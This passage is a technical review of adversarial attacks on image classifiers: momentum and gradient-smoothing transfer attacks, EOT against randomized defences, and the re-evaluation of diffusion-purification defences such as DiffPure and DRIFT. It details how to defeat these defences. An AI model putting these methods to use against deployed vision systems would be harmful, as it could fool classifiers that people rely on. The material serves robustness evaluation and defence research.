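An evaluator who cannot compute a model's gradients can still attack it with adversarial examples computed on a substitute model. The largest measured benefits of momentum and gradient smoothing are in these transfer attacks. Against normally trained models, momentum often adds 10 percentage points or more to the success rate of a ten-step attack, compared with a fraction of a point in most white-box tests. Part of that gain depends on a step size that puts the same attack without momentum at a disadvantage. Several newer methods outperform momentum, but much of their lead comes from computing extra gradients.

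### The original MI-FGSM experiment

Dong and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255, and the iterative attacks ran for 10 steps with μ = 1. On Inception v3, the substitute, both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM succeeded on every image. On Inception v4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 48.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM.

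Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its transfer rate without computing any extra gradients. Dong and colleagues used four normally trained models as substitutes and tested the images made with each one on the other three. Across these 12 pairs, the success rate of the momentum version, MI-FGSM, was 1.8 to 3.0 times that of I-FGSM. On the substitutes themselves, the two attacks' success rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

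The other three models had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples from several models to the training data. Momentum roughly doubled the success rate on these models too, but adversarial examples generated on Inception v3 still succeeded only 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8% of the time.

Dong and colleagues also varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The attack's success rate on each of three target models rose until μ was about 1 and then fell. When μ is above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones. At μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has 512 times the weight of the last, so the earliest gradients largely determine the direction of the whole run.

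As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the substitute. They found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without. These steadier directions may also help by producing a larger perturbation in the ℓ2 norm, they suggest.

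### The effect of the step size

A fair comparison must account for the size of the perturbation because, with a step size of ε/T, a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. If the signs of a pixel's gradients were random over ten steps of 1.6 levels, the pixel would typically end about 5 levels from its original value, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16. Plain iteration may therefore transfer poorly partly because it uses less of the allowed perturbation. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, success on another model grew roughly in proportion to ε, so a smaller perturbation makes the attack noticeably less successful.

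Results from Wu and colleagues support this account. Their plain attack took five steps of 5 pixel levels within a limit of 15, so a pixel could reverse direction and still reach the limit. It beat FGSM on 22 of 30 pairs of models. The eight exceptions were all attacks created on VGG networks, an older architecture, and used against ResNets or DenseNets.

Tao and colleagues measured how much attacked images differ from the originals using Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. At the same ε, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. This shows that two attacks with the same limit can alter images by very different amounts, although the distance does not directly measure perturbation size.

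### Smoothing and momentum at equal cost

Wu and colleagues compared the plain attack with the smoothed one and allowed 100 gradients per image for each. Adversarial images computed on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152 50.1% of the time with the plain attack and 80.6% with smoothing. Smoothing raised the success rate on all 20 pairs of models tested, by 4 to 33 percentage points. The gains were smallest between two VGG networks, where the plain attack already succeeded on more than 90% of images.

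In this comparison, both attacks used the same number of gradients, but the plain attack took 100 steps and the smoothed attack took five. In the comparison with momentum, both attacks took five steps, but smoothing used 20 gradients per step and momentum used one. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the two pairs of models that appear in all of these experiments.

| Attack | Gradients per image | DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 |
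|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 5 steps | 5 | 58.7 | 15.9 |
| Plain, 100 steps | 100 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| Momentum, 5 steps | 5 | 68.7 | 28.4 |
| Smoothing, 5 steps | 100 | 80.3 | 44.7 |
| Smoothing and momentum, 5 steps | 100 | 86.7 | 60.9 |

The five-step momentum attack beat the plain iterative attack by 10.0 and 12.5 points when the plain attack also took five steps, and by 6.5 and 4.3 points when it took 100. The plain attack transferred better with 100 steps than with five, so extra steps do not always cause the decline that Dong and colleagues saw.

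These rows come from three experiments with different random images, and the description of the momentum experiment does not repeat the value of ε. Wu and colleagues also ran the smoothed attack with the same settings in the equal-budget experiment, where it scored 82.2% and 49.2%. The images in that experiment were probably a little easier to attack, which would have favoured the 100-step plain attack.

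Smoothing beat momentum by 11.6 and 16.3 points, but it used 20 times as many gradients. The table has no momentum attack that also uses 100 gradients, so it cannot show which change is better with the same number of gradients. It does show that the two work well together, because adding momentum to the smoothed attack raised the success rate by 6.4 and 16.2 points without using more gradients.

### Variance tuning

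Variance tuning also combines momentum with gradients from noisy copies. Wang and He introduced it in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), and its best-known form, VMI-FGSM, adds a correction to the gradient in MI-FGSM. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the correction is

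V(x) = E[∇ₓL(x′, y)] − ∇ₓL(x, y),

where x′ is a random point near x. The "variance" in the name is this difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at x, not a statistical variance. The accumulated gradient becomes

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇ₓL(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ)) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ)‖₁.

The gradient at xₜ cancels because it is added once and subtracted once inside V, leaving only the average gradient over nearby points. In this form, VMI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with smoothed gradients, using uniform noise instead of Wu and colleagues' Gaussian noise. If the code takes V from the previous step, the cancellation is only approximate. β sets the size of the neighbourhood, and β = 0 gives ordinary MI-FGSM.

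Wang and He report success rates for adversarial examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4: 43.6% for MI-FGSM, 51.7% for its look-ahead version, NI-FGSM, and 71.7% for VMI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM used more gradients than the other two. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) gives its setting as 20 additional samples per step. With the gradient at the current input, that makes 210 gradients in ten steps, compared with 10 for each of the other two attacks.

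Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested whether the correction in variance tuning matters. They built a simpler attack that averages gradients over copies of the input with uniform noise added, using the same number of gradient computations per step. It lowered the target models' accuracy more than variance tuning did. They obtained the same result for two other methods that average gradients over altered inputs, and concluded that the averaging and the altered inputs may matter more than the mechanisms the methods' inventors proposed. The improvement from MI-FGSM to VMI-FGSM is therefore better evidence for smoothing than for variance tuning.

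### Results on newer models

Most early experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and process them as a sequence, so an attack that transfers between convolutional networks may not transfer to vision transformers.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers both types. The attacks used ResNet-50 as the substitute and were run on 1,000 images, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps of ε/10. The table gives success rates in percent on four of the 12 targets, and the last column gives the mean over all 12. This mean excludes the substitute, which the benchmark's own averages include. MEF, the strongest of the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, searches for inputs whose neighbours also have a high loss.

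| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | Mean of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 40.8 | 35.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 75.7 |

The original ranking holds, with MI-FGSM beating I-FGSM and VMI-FGSM beating MI-FGSM on all 12 targets. FGSM also beat I-FGSM on every target, as expected if steps of ε/10 leave part of the budget unused. On the two vision transformers in the table, momentum added 7.0 points for ViT and 12.4 for Swin, and variance tuning added another 17.4 and 25.4, respectively.

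On the adversarially trained model, the first five attacks are within about two points of each other. The benchmark's formula counts every misclassified adversarial image as a success, so some of the 40% may be images the model would have misclassified without an attack. If so, the small differences are weak evidence of how the attacks compare.

The benchmark does not give every attack the same number of gradient computations, but this difference only partly explains the ranking. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients at points along the previous step's direction, had a mean success rate of 50.9%, slightly above VMI-FGSM. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* lists it with 11 samples per step, about half as many as VMI-FGSM. GI-FGSM, which takes a few large steps to build up momentum before the attack begins, reached 40.1%, seven points above MI-FGSM. The same list gives it only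 five extra steps.

Wang and colleagues report that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM did worse than it, and they blame unfair comparisons. One of these, the Adam-based AI-FGTM, had an average success rate of 31.0%, lower than even MI-FGSM. Attacks that also transform the image at random did better than most of the purely gradient-based ones. The strongest, OPS, succeeded on at least 88.9% of images for 10 of the 12 targets.

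Tao and colleagues tested whether stronger white-box attacks transfer better. They attacked a ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255 and tested the resulting images on other models, including a small vision transformer. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | ResNet-34 (source) | Inception v3 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 20.6 | 8.6 |
| PGD | 98.7 | 20.5 | 8.8 |
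| Auto-PGD | 99.6 | 20.8 | 8.7 |
| AutoAttack | 99.6 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 36.8 | 17.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.4 | 25.0 |

Neither AutoAttack, the standard white-box test, nor Auto-PGD transferred better than ten plain gradient steps. Auto-PGD may have transferred poorly because its momentum is much weaker than that of MI-FGSM. A stronger attack called NCS reached a 62.8% success rate on Inception v3, but ten steps took 288 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for MI-FGSM.

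Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that noise can help without extra gradients. They used each of ten architectures in turn as the substitute, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and a network of another type. They tested the attacks on 5,000 images that every target classified correctly. Each attack took 100 steps of 1/255 within ε = 8/255, so even a pixel whose change often reversed direction had enough steps to reach the limit.

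I-FGSM left the targets with an average accuracy of 91.6%. The strongest combination of methods reduced this to 42.4% with the same number of gradient computations. It used momentum and, before each gradient computation, randomly altered the input by adding uniform noise, resizing and shifting the image, and dropping patches of the perturbation.

This attack computed only one gradient per step, on one altered copy of the image. Momentum then averaged the gradients from successive copies, which gives some of the benefit of smoothing without computing 20 gradients at each step. The three versions of momentum that Li and colleagues tried in this combination differed by only 0.04 points. The comparison does not separate the effect of the uniform noise from that of the other alterations. Adding more alterations made the attack slightly weaker, possibly because the altered images no longer resembled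 normal ones.

### Choosing the substitute

The substitute can affect the success rate as much as the attack does. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the plain five-step attack from VGG-13 succeeded on 90.7% of images against VGG-16 but only 15.9% against DenseNet-121. The same attack from DenseNet-121 succeeded on 58.7% against VGG-13. Similarity between VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference between their two rates on its own.

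Wu and colleagues also found that accurate models made better substitutes and that, among accurate models, attacks from smaller ones usually transferred better. LeNet, an early convolutional network, had only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain attacks from LeNet fooled a ResNet-20 on 30.8% of images, compared with 92.9% for attacks from a DenseNet. Smoothing raised the LeNet attack's success rate by less than one percentage point, so it could not compensate for a poor substitute.

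*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) argued that attacks designed for convolutional networks are much less effective when applied directly to vision transformers. Li and colleagues found that general-purpose attacks can work well with a transformer as the substitute. With their strongest combination, a vision transformer (ViT-B) was the best of the ten substitutes and left the other models with 32.7% accuracy. ResNet-50 left them with 35.7%, and Inception v3, the substitute in many early experiments, was the worst at 58.6%. With plain I-FGSM, however, ResNet-50 was the best substitute, so the choice also depends on the attack.

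An evaluator can attack several substitutes at once by averaging their logits. Dong and colleagues did this with three models at a time and tested the resulting images on a fourth. The success rate ranged from 43.5% to 72.1% with I-FGSM and from 69.6% to 87.9% with MI-FGSM. Averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.

Attacks on three substitute models need a gradient through each model at every step, so they take about three times as much compute as an attack on one. For each target, MI-FGSM on the best single substitute either beat I-FGSM on three substitutes or came within about two points of it. Adding momentum therefore helped about as much as adding two models, although an evaluator may not know in advance which substitute is best.

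Attacking an ensemble of substitutes also made attacks more successful against adversarially trained models. Dong and colleagues attacked six of seven models together for 20 steps and tested the resulting images on the remaining one. Success rates on the three adversarially trained targets rose from 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% with I-FGSM to 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% with MI-FGSM. Smoothing also improves ensemble attacks. Wu and colleagues used an ensemble of three ResNets as the substitute and computed 200 gradients per image through it. Their attack pushed the correct label out of DenseNet-121's top five on 43.0% of images with plain iteration and 75.5% with smoothing.

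Adversarially trained models can also serve as substitutes. Li and colleagues replaced a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and attacked nine normally trained models. With I-FGSM, this change lowered the targets' average accuracy from 87.8% to 47.5%, a larger drop than most attack improvements achieve. With the strongest combination of momentum and altered inputs, the adversarially trained substitute was less effective than the standard one, leaving average accuracy at 43.0% compared with 35.7%, so the gains from changing the substitute and improving the attack are not additive.

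Transfer also depends on how the target was trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer tests, they used both versions of four small architectures as substitutes and of eight larger ones as targets. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels of the image. The table shows the targets' average accuracy in percent at ε = 16/255. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

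| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Standard | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Switching to adversarially trained substitutes lowered accuracy by 35 points on adversarially trained targets but by only 6 points on standard ones. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern for convolutional networks and vision transformers. They chose the 2,000 test images at random, without checking that each target classified them correctly, so differences between the two columns may reflect ordinary accuracy as well as transfer. Comparing the two rows within a column avoids this problem. The experiment tests the effect of the substitute but not of the update rule, because it does not include MIG without momentum.

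Evaluators should match the substitute's training to the target's. Tested only with standard substitutes, the adversarially trained targets would have seemed to withstand nearly half of the attacks. When the same attack used better-matched substitutes, the targets classified only about one image in eight correctly.

### Transfer rates and white-box robustness

A low transfer rate may mean that the target is robust, or only that the target and the substitute fail on different inputs. A simple transfer attack tries one altered version of each image on the target. If the target classifies that version correctly, another version within the same perturbation budget may still fool it, and a white-box attack can search for one directly.

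Inception v4 is an example of how large the difference can be. The table uses Dong and colleagues' results at ε = 16. All the images were classified correctly before the attack, so accuracy after the attack is 100% minus the success rate.

| Model used to compute the attack | Attack | Accuracy of Inception v4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | I-FGSM | 77.2 |
| Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 51.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | MI-FGSM | 37.9 |
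| Three other models together | MI-FGSM | 18.8 |
| Inception v4 itself | I-FGSM | 0.1 |

The model and the perturbation budget are the same in every row. An evaluator who ran only the plain transfer attack could conclude that Inception v4 resists more than three quarters of attacks, although ten plain steps using the model's own gradients fool it on nearly every image. Momentum and better substitute models bring the robustness estimate closer to the white-box result, but the strongest transfer attack in the table still fails on almost one image in five.

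How an evaluator passes images to the target can also change the result. Many target models resize and crop an image before classifying it, which partly disrupts the perturbation. Li and colleagues found that including these steps raised average accuracy after a plain attack from 86.2% to 87.8%. An evaluation that omits them overstates the danger to the deployed system, but this small increase doesn't measure the model's accuracy against an attacker who knows the steps and includes them in the search.

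When no white-box access is available, running several attacks gives a tighter estimate of robustness than running one. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack for every pair of models and reported the highest transfer rate. It used 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, so ordinary errors did not affect the result. More strictly, an evaluator can count an image as robust only if the target classifies it correctly after every attack from every substitute.

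## Testing models with random or unreliable gradients

Some models contain randomness, so they can label the same image differently on different queries. A defence may rotate the image at random before classifying it, add noise inside the network, or use a diffusion model to clean up the image. The gradient then changes each time it is computed, even for the same input. An attack that doesn't average out this noise can make the model look much more robust than it is.

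### Averaging over the model's randomness

Obfuscated gradients are gradients that a defence makes useless to an attacker, whether or not its designers intended this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper that made the term standard, handles random models with expectation over transformation (EOT). If θ stands for one random draw, such as a rotation angle, and f_θ for the model under that draw, EOT maximises the expected loss E[L(f_θ(x), y)]. The gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, so the attack can estimate it by averaging m gradients at the current input:

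xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign((1/m) Σ ∇ₓL(f_θⱼ(xₜ), y))), summed over j = 1, …, m.

Each θⱼ is a fresh draw. For ℓ2 attacks on models that average over Gaussian noise, *Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) gives a version that divides the summed gradient by its length instead of taking the sign. Gradient smoothing applies almost the same formula to a fixed model, but the evaluator chooses the noise and changes the loss by adding it, whereas in EOT the noise is part of the model under test.

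EOT needs a defence with a usable gradient. If a component has none, evaluators often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real component on the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function, often the identity, when computing the gradient.

Some random models average their probabilities over many draws before choosing a label. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats this averaged classifier as the proper target of an attack. The averaged classifier's loss is −log E[p_θ(y)], which differs from the average cross-entropy. Suppose two draws are equally likely, and the correct class has probability 0.9 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The average cross-entropy weights the two draws' log-probability gradients equally, although the model already fails on the second draw. The averaged classifier's loss puts about 99% of the weight on the first draw's gradient.

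### Momentum as an average over steps

Momentum also averages gradients, but over steps instead of over draws at one point. An exponential average gives weight (1 − μ)μᵏ to the gradient from k steps ago. If each gradient has independent noise with variance s² and the true gradient stays constant, the variance of the average is

s²(1 − μ)²(1 + μ² + μ⁴ + …) = s² · (1 − μ)/(1 + μ).

The mean of n samples has variance s²/n, so the exponential average is as precise as a mean of (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) samples, which is 19 for μ = 0.9 and three for μ = 0.5. It requires only one gradient computation per step. A momentum attack that accumulates raw gradients follows this average multiplied by a constant, which the sign function removes. The precision builds up gradually, and after ten steps with μ = 0.9 it equals that of a mean of about nine samples.

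Momentum introduces bias because the input moves between steps and the older gradients belong to earlier positions. At μ = 0.9, the gradients in the average have a weighted mean age of nine steps. If the true gradient of a pixel changes by c per step, the momentum average is off by 9c, while its random error is 0.23s, where s is the random error of a single gradient. The bias exceeds the random error once c is more than about 2.5% of s. Averaging 19 fresh samples at the current input would give the same random error without bias, but would require computing 19 gradients per step.

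Smaller steps reduce the bias. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel could travel 18/255 in nine steps without clipping, which is more than the 16/255 width of its allowed interval. With α = 0.1/255, it could travel at most 0.9/255 in nine steps.

Normalising each gradient before accumulating it also biases MI-FGSM on random models. Suppose the input is a single pixel whose gradient is +4 in a quarter of the draws and −1 in the rest. The mean is +0.25, so the attack should move the pixel up. Normalisation turns the gradients into +1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5, so the attack tends to move the pixel down however long it runs. Plain sign steps with one sample each drift down for the same reason. If the attack averages 20 raw gradients before taking the sign, it moves the pixel up 59% of the time and down 23% of the time. When gradient sizes vary a lot between draws, an evaluator should therefore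 average several raw gradients at each step or drop the normalisation.

### More samples or more steps

An attack with k steps and m samples per step uses k × m gradients. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A run of 100 steps with one sample each moves the pixel about 8 steps in the right direction on average, with a spread of about 10 steps. A run of 10 steps with ten samples each moves it about 2.5 steps, with a spread of about 3.1. If the steps in the second run are 3.2 times as long, the two runs move the pixel about equally far and equally reliably. Plain iteration therefore averages out much of the noise without EOT if it uses more and smaller steps.

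Momentum should help a run with many small steps. With 2,000 gradients, an evaluator could take 100 steps with 20 samples each, or 2,000 steps with one sample each, μ = 0.9 and a step size 1/20 as large. Both attacks follow an average of about 20 gradients. In the momentum run, these gradients are on average nine small steps old, less than half of one large step, so the bias from using old gradients should be small. The momentum run also updates its direction 20 times as often. However, a graphics processor can compute 20 samples in parallel, while the steps must run one after another.

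The published tests compare samples with steps but leave out momentum. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-attacked five random defences that earlier work had broken with EOT. They switched EOT off by using one gradient sample per step (m = 1), and in most cases reduced the step size. The table gives steps × samples, with the success rate in brackets.

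| Defence | Original attack with EOT | Attack without EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Guo et al. | 1,000 × 30 (100%) | 1,000 × 1 (99.0%) |
| Xie et al. | 1,000 × 30 (100%) | 200 × 1 (100%) |
| Dhillon et al. | 500 × 10 (100%) | 500 × 1 (100%) |
| Xiao et al. | 100 × 1,000 (100%) | 40,000 × 1 (98.4%) |
| Roth et al. | 100 × 40 (100%) | 4,000 × 1 (96.1%) |

Gao and colleagues conclude that these defences are not random enough to require EOT, since ordinary iteration already averages over their randomness. For the first four defences, the attack without EOT also used far fewer gradients. Only the last row compares the attacks at an equal budget, and there EOT found slightly more failures.

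EOT had a clearer advantage against randomized smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the input and takes a majority vote. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, targeted attacks on ImageNet images succeeded 40.3% of the time using EOT with 100 steps of ten samples each, and 34.8% using plain PGD with 1,000 steps of one sample each. With less noise, plain PGD did well when run for more steps. All these attacks used constant step sizes, so adding momentum to the 1,000-step run might have narrowed the 5.5-point gap, but the study didn't test this.

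The same study explains why random preprocessing often provides little lasting protection. The noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary images, so defenders usually retrain it on noisy ones. As the model learns to ignore the noise, the noise stops hindering the attack. In experiments with up to six random transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

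The number of samples an attack needs varies between defences. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain from more than ten samples per step. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than standard PGD against its own defence. An evaluator can check whether an attack uses enough samples by doubling the number and seeing whether robust accuracy falls.

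Repeating a weak attack doesn't replace this check. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added trainable noise to the weights of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 45.94% robust accuracy against seven-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points over five trials. The small deviation shows that the result is repeatable, but not how far robust accuracy would fall with more steps or samples.

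### Purification by a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. DiffPure, the best-known purification defence, adds Gaussian noise to the input to drown out any adversarial perturbation, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. An attacker has to compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on such defences to high memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

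*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the original DiffPure evaluation found 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead used a surrogate, a shorter denoising process whose gradient fits in memory. The table gives their results for DiffPure at ε = 8/255.

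| Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Approximate | 81.45 |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60 |
| PGD with EOT, 200 steps × 20 samples | Surrogate | 46.84 |

Switching from the adjoint method to the surrogate lowered robust accuracy by 27.5 points. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another purification defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients. Lee and Kim recommend computing the gradient through the full defence where memory allows, and using a surrogate otherwise.

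PGD also beat AutoAttack by 16.8 points on DiffPure. One possible reason is that Auto-PGD, which AutoAttack includes, sets its step size by comparing losses. If noise dominates the comparisons, only about half the steps appear to raise the loss. Auto-PGD needs 75% to keep its step size, so it keeps halving it. In a 100-step run, the step size could fall from 2ε to ε/64 by step 93. Auto-PGD also returns to the point with the highest measured loss, which may be highest only because of noise.

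Later evaluations computed gradients through the whole process with checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest. *ADBM* (2024) used this with PGD and many EOT samples, and measured between 41.0% and 45.8% for DiffPure, depending on the sampler and the number of denoising steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found DiffPure and GDMP weaker than their original papers had claimed.

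*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also reported errors in the checkpointing code. Rounding sometimes made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other code ignored part of the gradient in defences that use the original image during denoising. With corrected gradients, ten attack steps reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% when each image was classified from a single purification. One earlier evaluation had reported 62.11%, although Lee and Kim had already measured 46.84% with a much longer attack.

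Kassis and colleagues then changed how they counted failures. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure with ten gradient samples per step. The 100-step runs stopped early if the attack succeeded.

| Classifier | Steps | An attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | Any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | 30.86 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | Any of 10 purifications fails | 17.19 |
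| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | A majority of 10 purifications fails | 39.45 |

The scoring rule alone accounts for a 22-point difference in the last two rows. Each figure comes from 256 images, so it has a sampling error of about five or six points either way.

Kassis and colleagues also used the corrected gradients to re-run two attacks that others had designed against purification defences. Under majority voting on DiffPure, DiffAttack matched the standard attack and DiffHammer beat it by three images. Correct gradients made far more difference than special attack methods. For MimicDiffusion, a defence that uses the input only to guide denoising, the original evaluation had not computed meaningful gradients. Its reported robust accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications and to 2.73% when any single failure counted against the defence.

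Their strongest attack changes neighbouring pixels together, because purification removes these smooth changes less easily. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% under a majority vote of 128 predictions. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so this result is not a robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

*TARO* (2026) proposes a newer purification defence and tests it against this attack with 20 samples per step. A version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%, while TARO remained substantially more robust. TARO's result, like DiffPure's 70.64%, comes from the paper that proposed the defence, and the test used fewer samples than the 128 in the original CIFAR-10 attack.

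### The attacks in a defence paper

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) presents a defence designed to hinder gradient averaging. It places four small trained filters in front of an existing classifier and picks one at random for each query. The filters are trained to make the gradients through them point in different directions, so that the average is of little use to an attacker.

The paper tests DRIFT on four ImageNet classifiers with PGD, MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, AutoAttack and several other attacks. In the main comparison, the attacker knows the classifier but not the filters, so the attacks are in effect transfer attacks. MI-FGSM left robust accuracy 3 to 9 points lower than PGD did, and VMI-FGSM lowered it by a further 7 to 14 points. This fits the usual pattern in transfer attacks, but the results cannot show how well momentum works when the attacker also knows the filters.

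The adaptive tests include the filters but use only PGD and AutoAttack. A vision transformer (ViT-B/16) had 56.74% robust accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and five samples per step at ε = 4/255. The table gives the paper's results for the same classifier with more samples, as robust accuracy in percent.

| ε | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
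| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At ε = 4/255, increasing the number of samples from five to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling. The headline result of 56.74% therefore greatly overestimates robustness. The first entry also exceeds the classifier's reported clean accuracy of 80.48%, so the two figures probably come from different images or random draws.

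An attacker may not need random sampling against DRIFT. If DRIFT picks its four filters with equal probability and has no other randomness, the attacker can compute one gradient through each filter and get the exact average. This takes four gradients per step, fewer than the five in the headline attack, and five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. Momentum is another option that adds little computation. With μ = 0.9, five samples per step could give nearly the same precision as 95 samples without momentum, apart from the bias introduced by gradients from earlier steps.

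Guesmi and Shafique also combined EOT with BPDA, replacing the filters' gradient with the identity. This gave a robust accuracy of 64.17% on the vision transformer, higher than with EOT alone, because the filters are differentiable and BPDA replaced a correct gradient with a worse one. The lower figure from EOT alone is the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

The paper's checks for obfuscated gradients are weaker than they look. One compares the computed slope of the loss along random directions with the measured change in loss. The median discrepancy was between 0.005 and 0.008. For a 224-by-224 colour image and the reported median gradient length of 1.67, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 0.004, so the error is as large as the slope itself. Another check plots the loss around an image. The loss looks smooth, but the plot extends only 0.012 from the image along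 each direction in the ℓ2 norm, while a perturbation with ε = 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1.

The adaptive tests show that DRIFT is harder to attack than JPEG compression or BaRT, an older defence that applies random transformations. Under the same number of steps and samples, the robust accuracy of the other two defences fell to 11% or less. But the tests can't rule out that DRIFT's robust accuracy would be much lower under exact averaging, momentum or longer runs.

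### Counting failures when answers vary

A random model has an error rate on each input, which is the probability that one query gives a wrong label. The table shows how often three scoring rules would count a failure at different error rates, assuming independent queries.

| Error rate per query | One query | Any of 20 queries | Majority of 11 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | Almost 0% |
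| 5% | 5% | 64% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | Almost 100% | 75% |

If a clean image has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 64%. An attack that changes nothing would therefore appear to succeed on nearly two thirds of such images.

Keeping the best iterate makes the problem worse, because a random error at any step can then count as a successful attack. A run of 100 steps with ten queries at each makes 1,000 queries. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one error is 63%. Some of the failures behind DiffPure's 17.19% may therefore be chance errors. Voting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An input with a 30% error rate gets six or more wrong answers out of ten about 5% of the time, so over 100 separate votes, at least one will almost certainly give the wrong result.

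To confirm each failure, the evaluator uses one set of random draws to search for the most damaging input, then queries that input again with new draws and counts only the new answers. With 200 new draws, the standard error for a 5% error rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Querying the clean image the same number of times shows how much of the error rate the attack caused. New draws are also essential after an attack that used a fixed random seed, since the perturbation may work only for that seed.

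When a model decides by majority vote, the evaluator needs enough votes to settle close cases. If the error rate is 45%, the correct label should win a long vote, but a ten-query vote still gives six or more wrong answers 26% of the time. With 500 queries, the number Gao and colleagues used, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. *Stochastic Security* argues that attackers also need enough samples; they typically use only 10 to 30.

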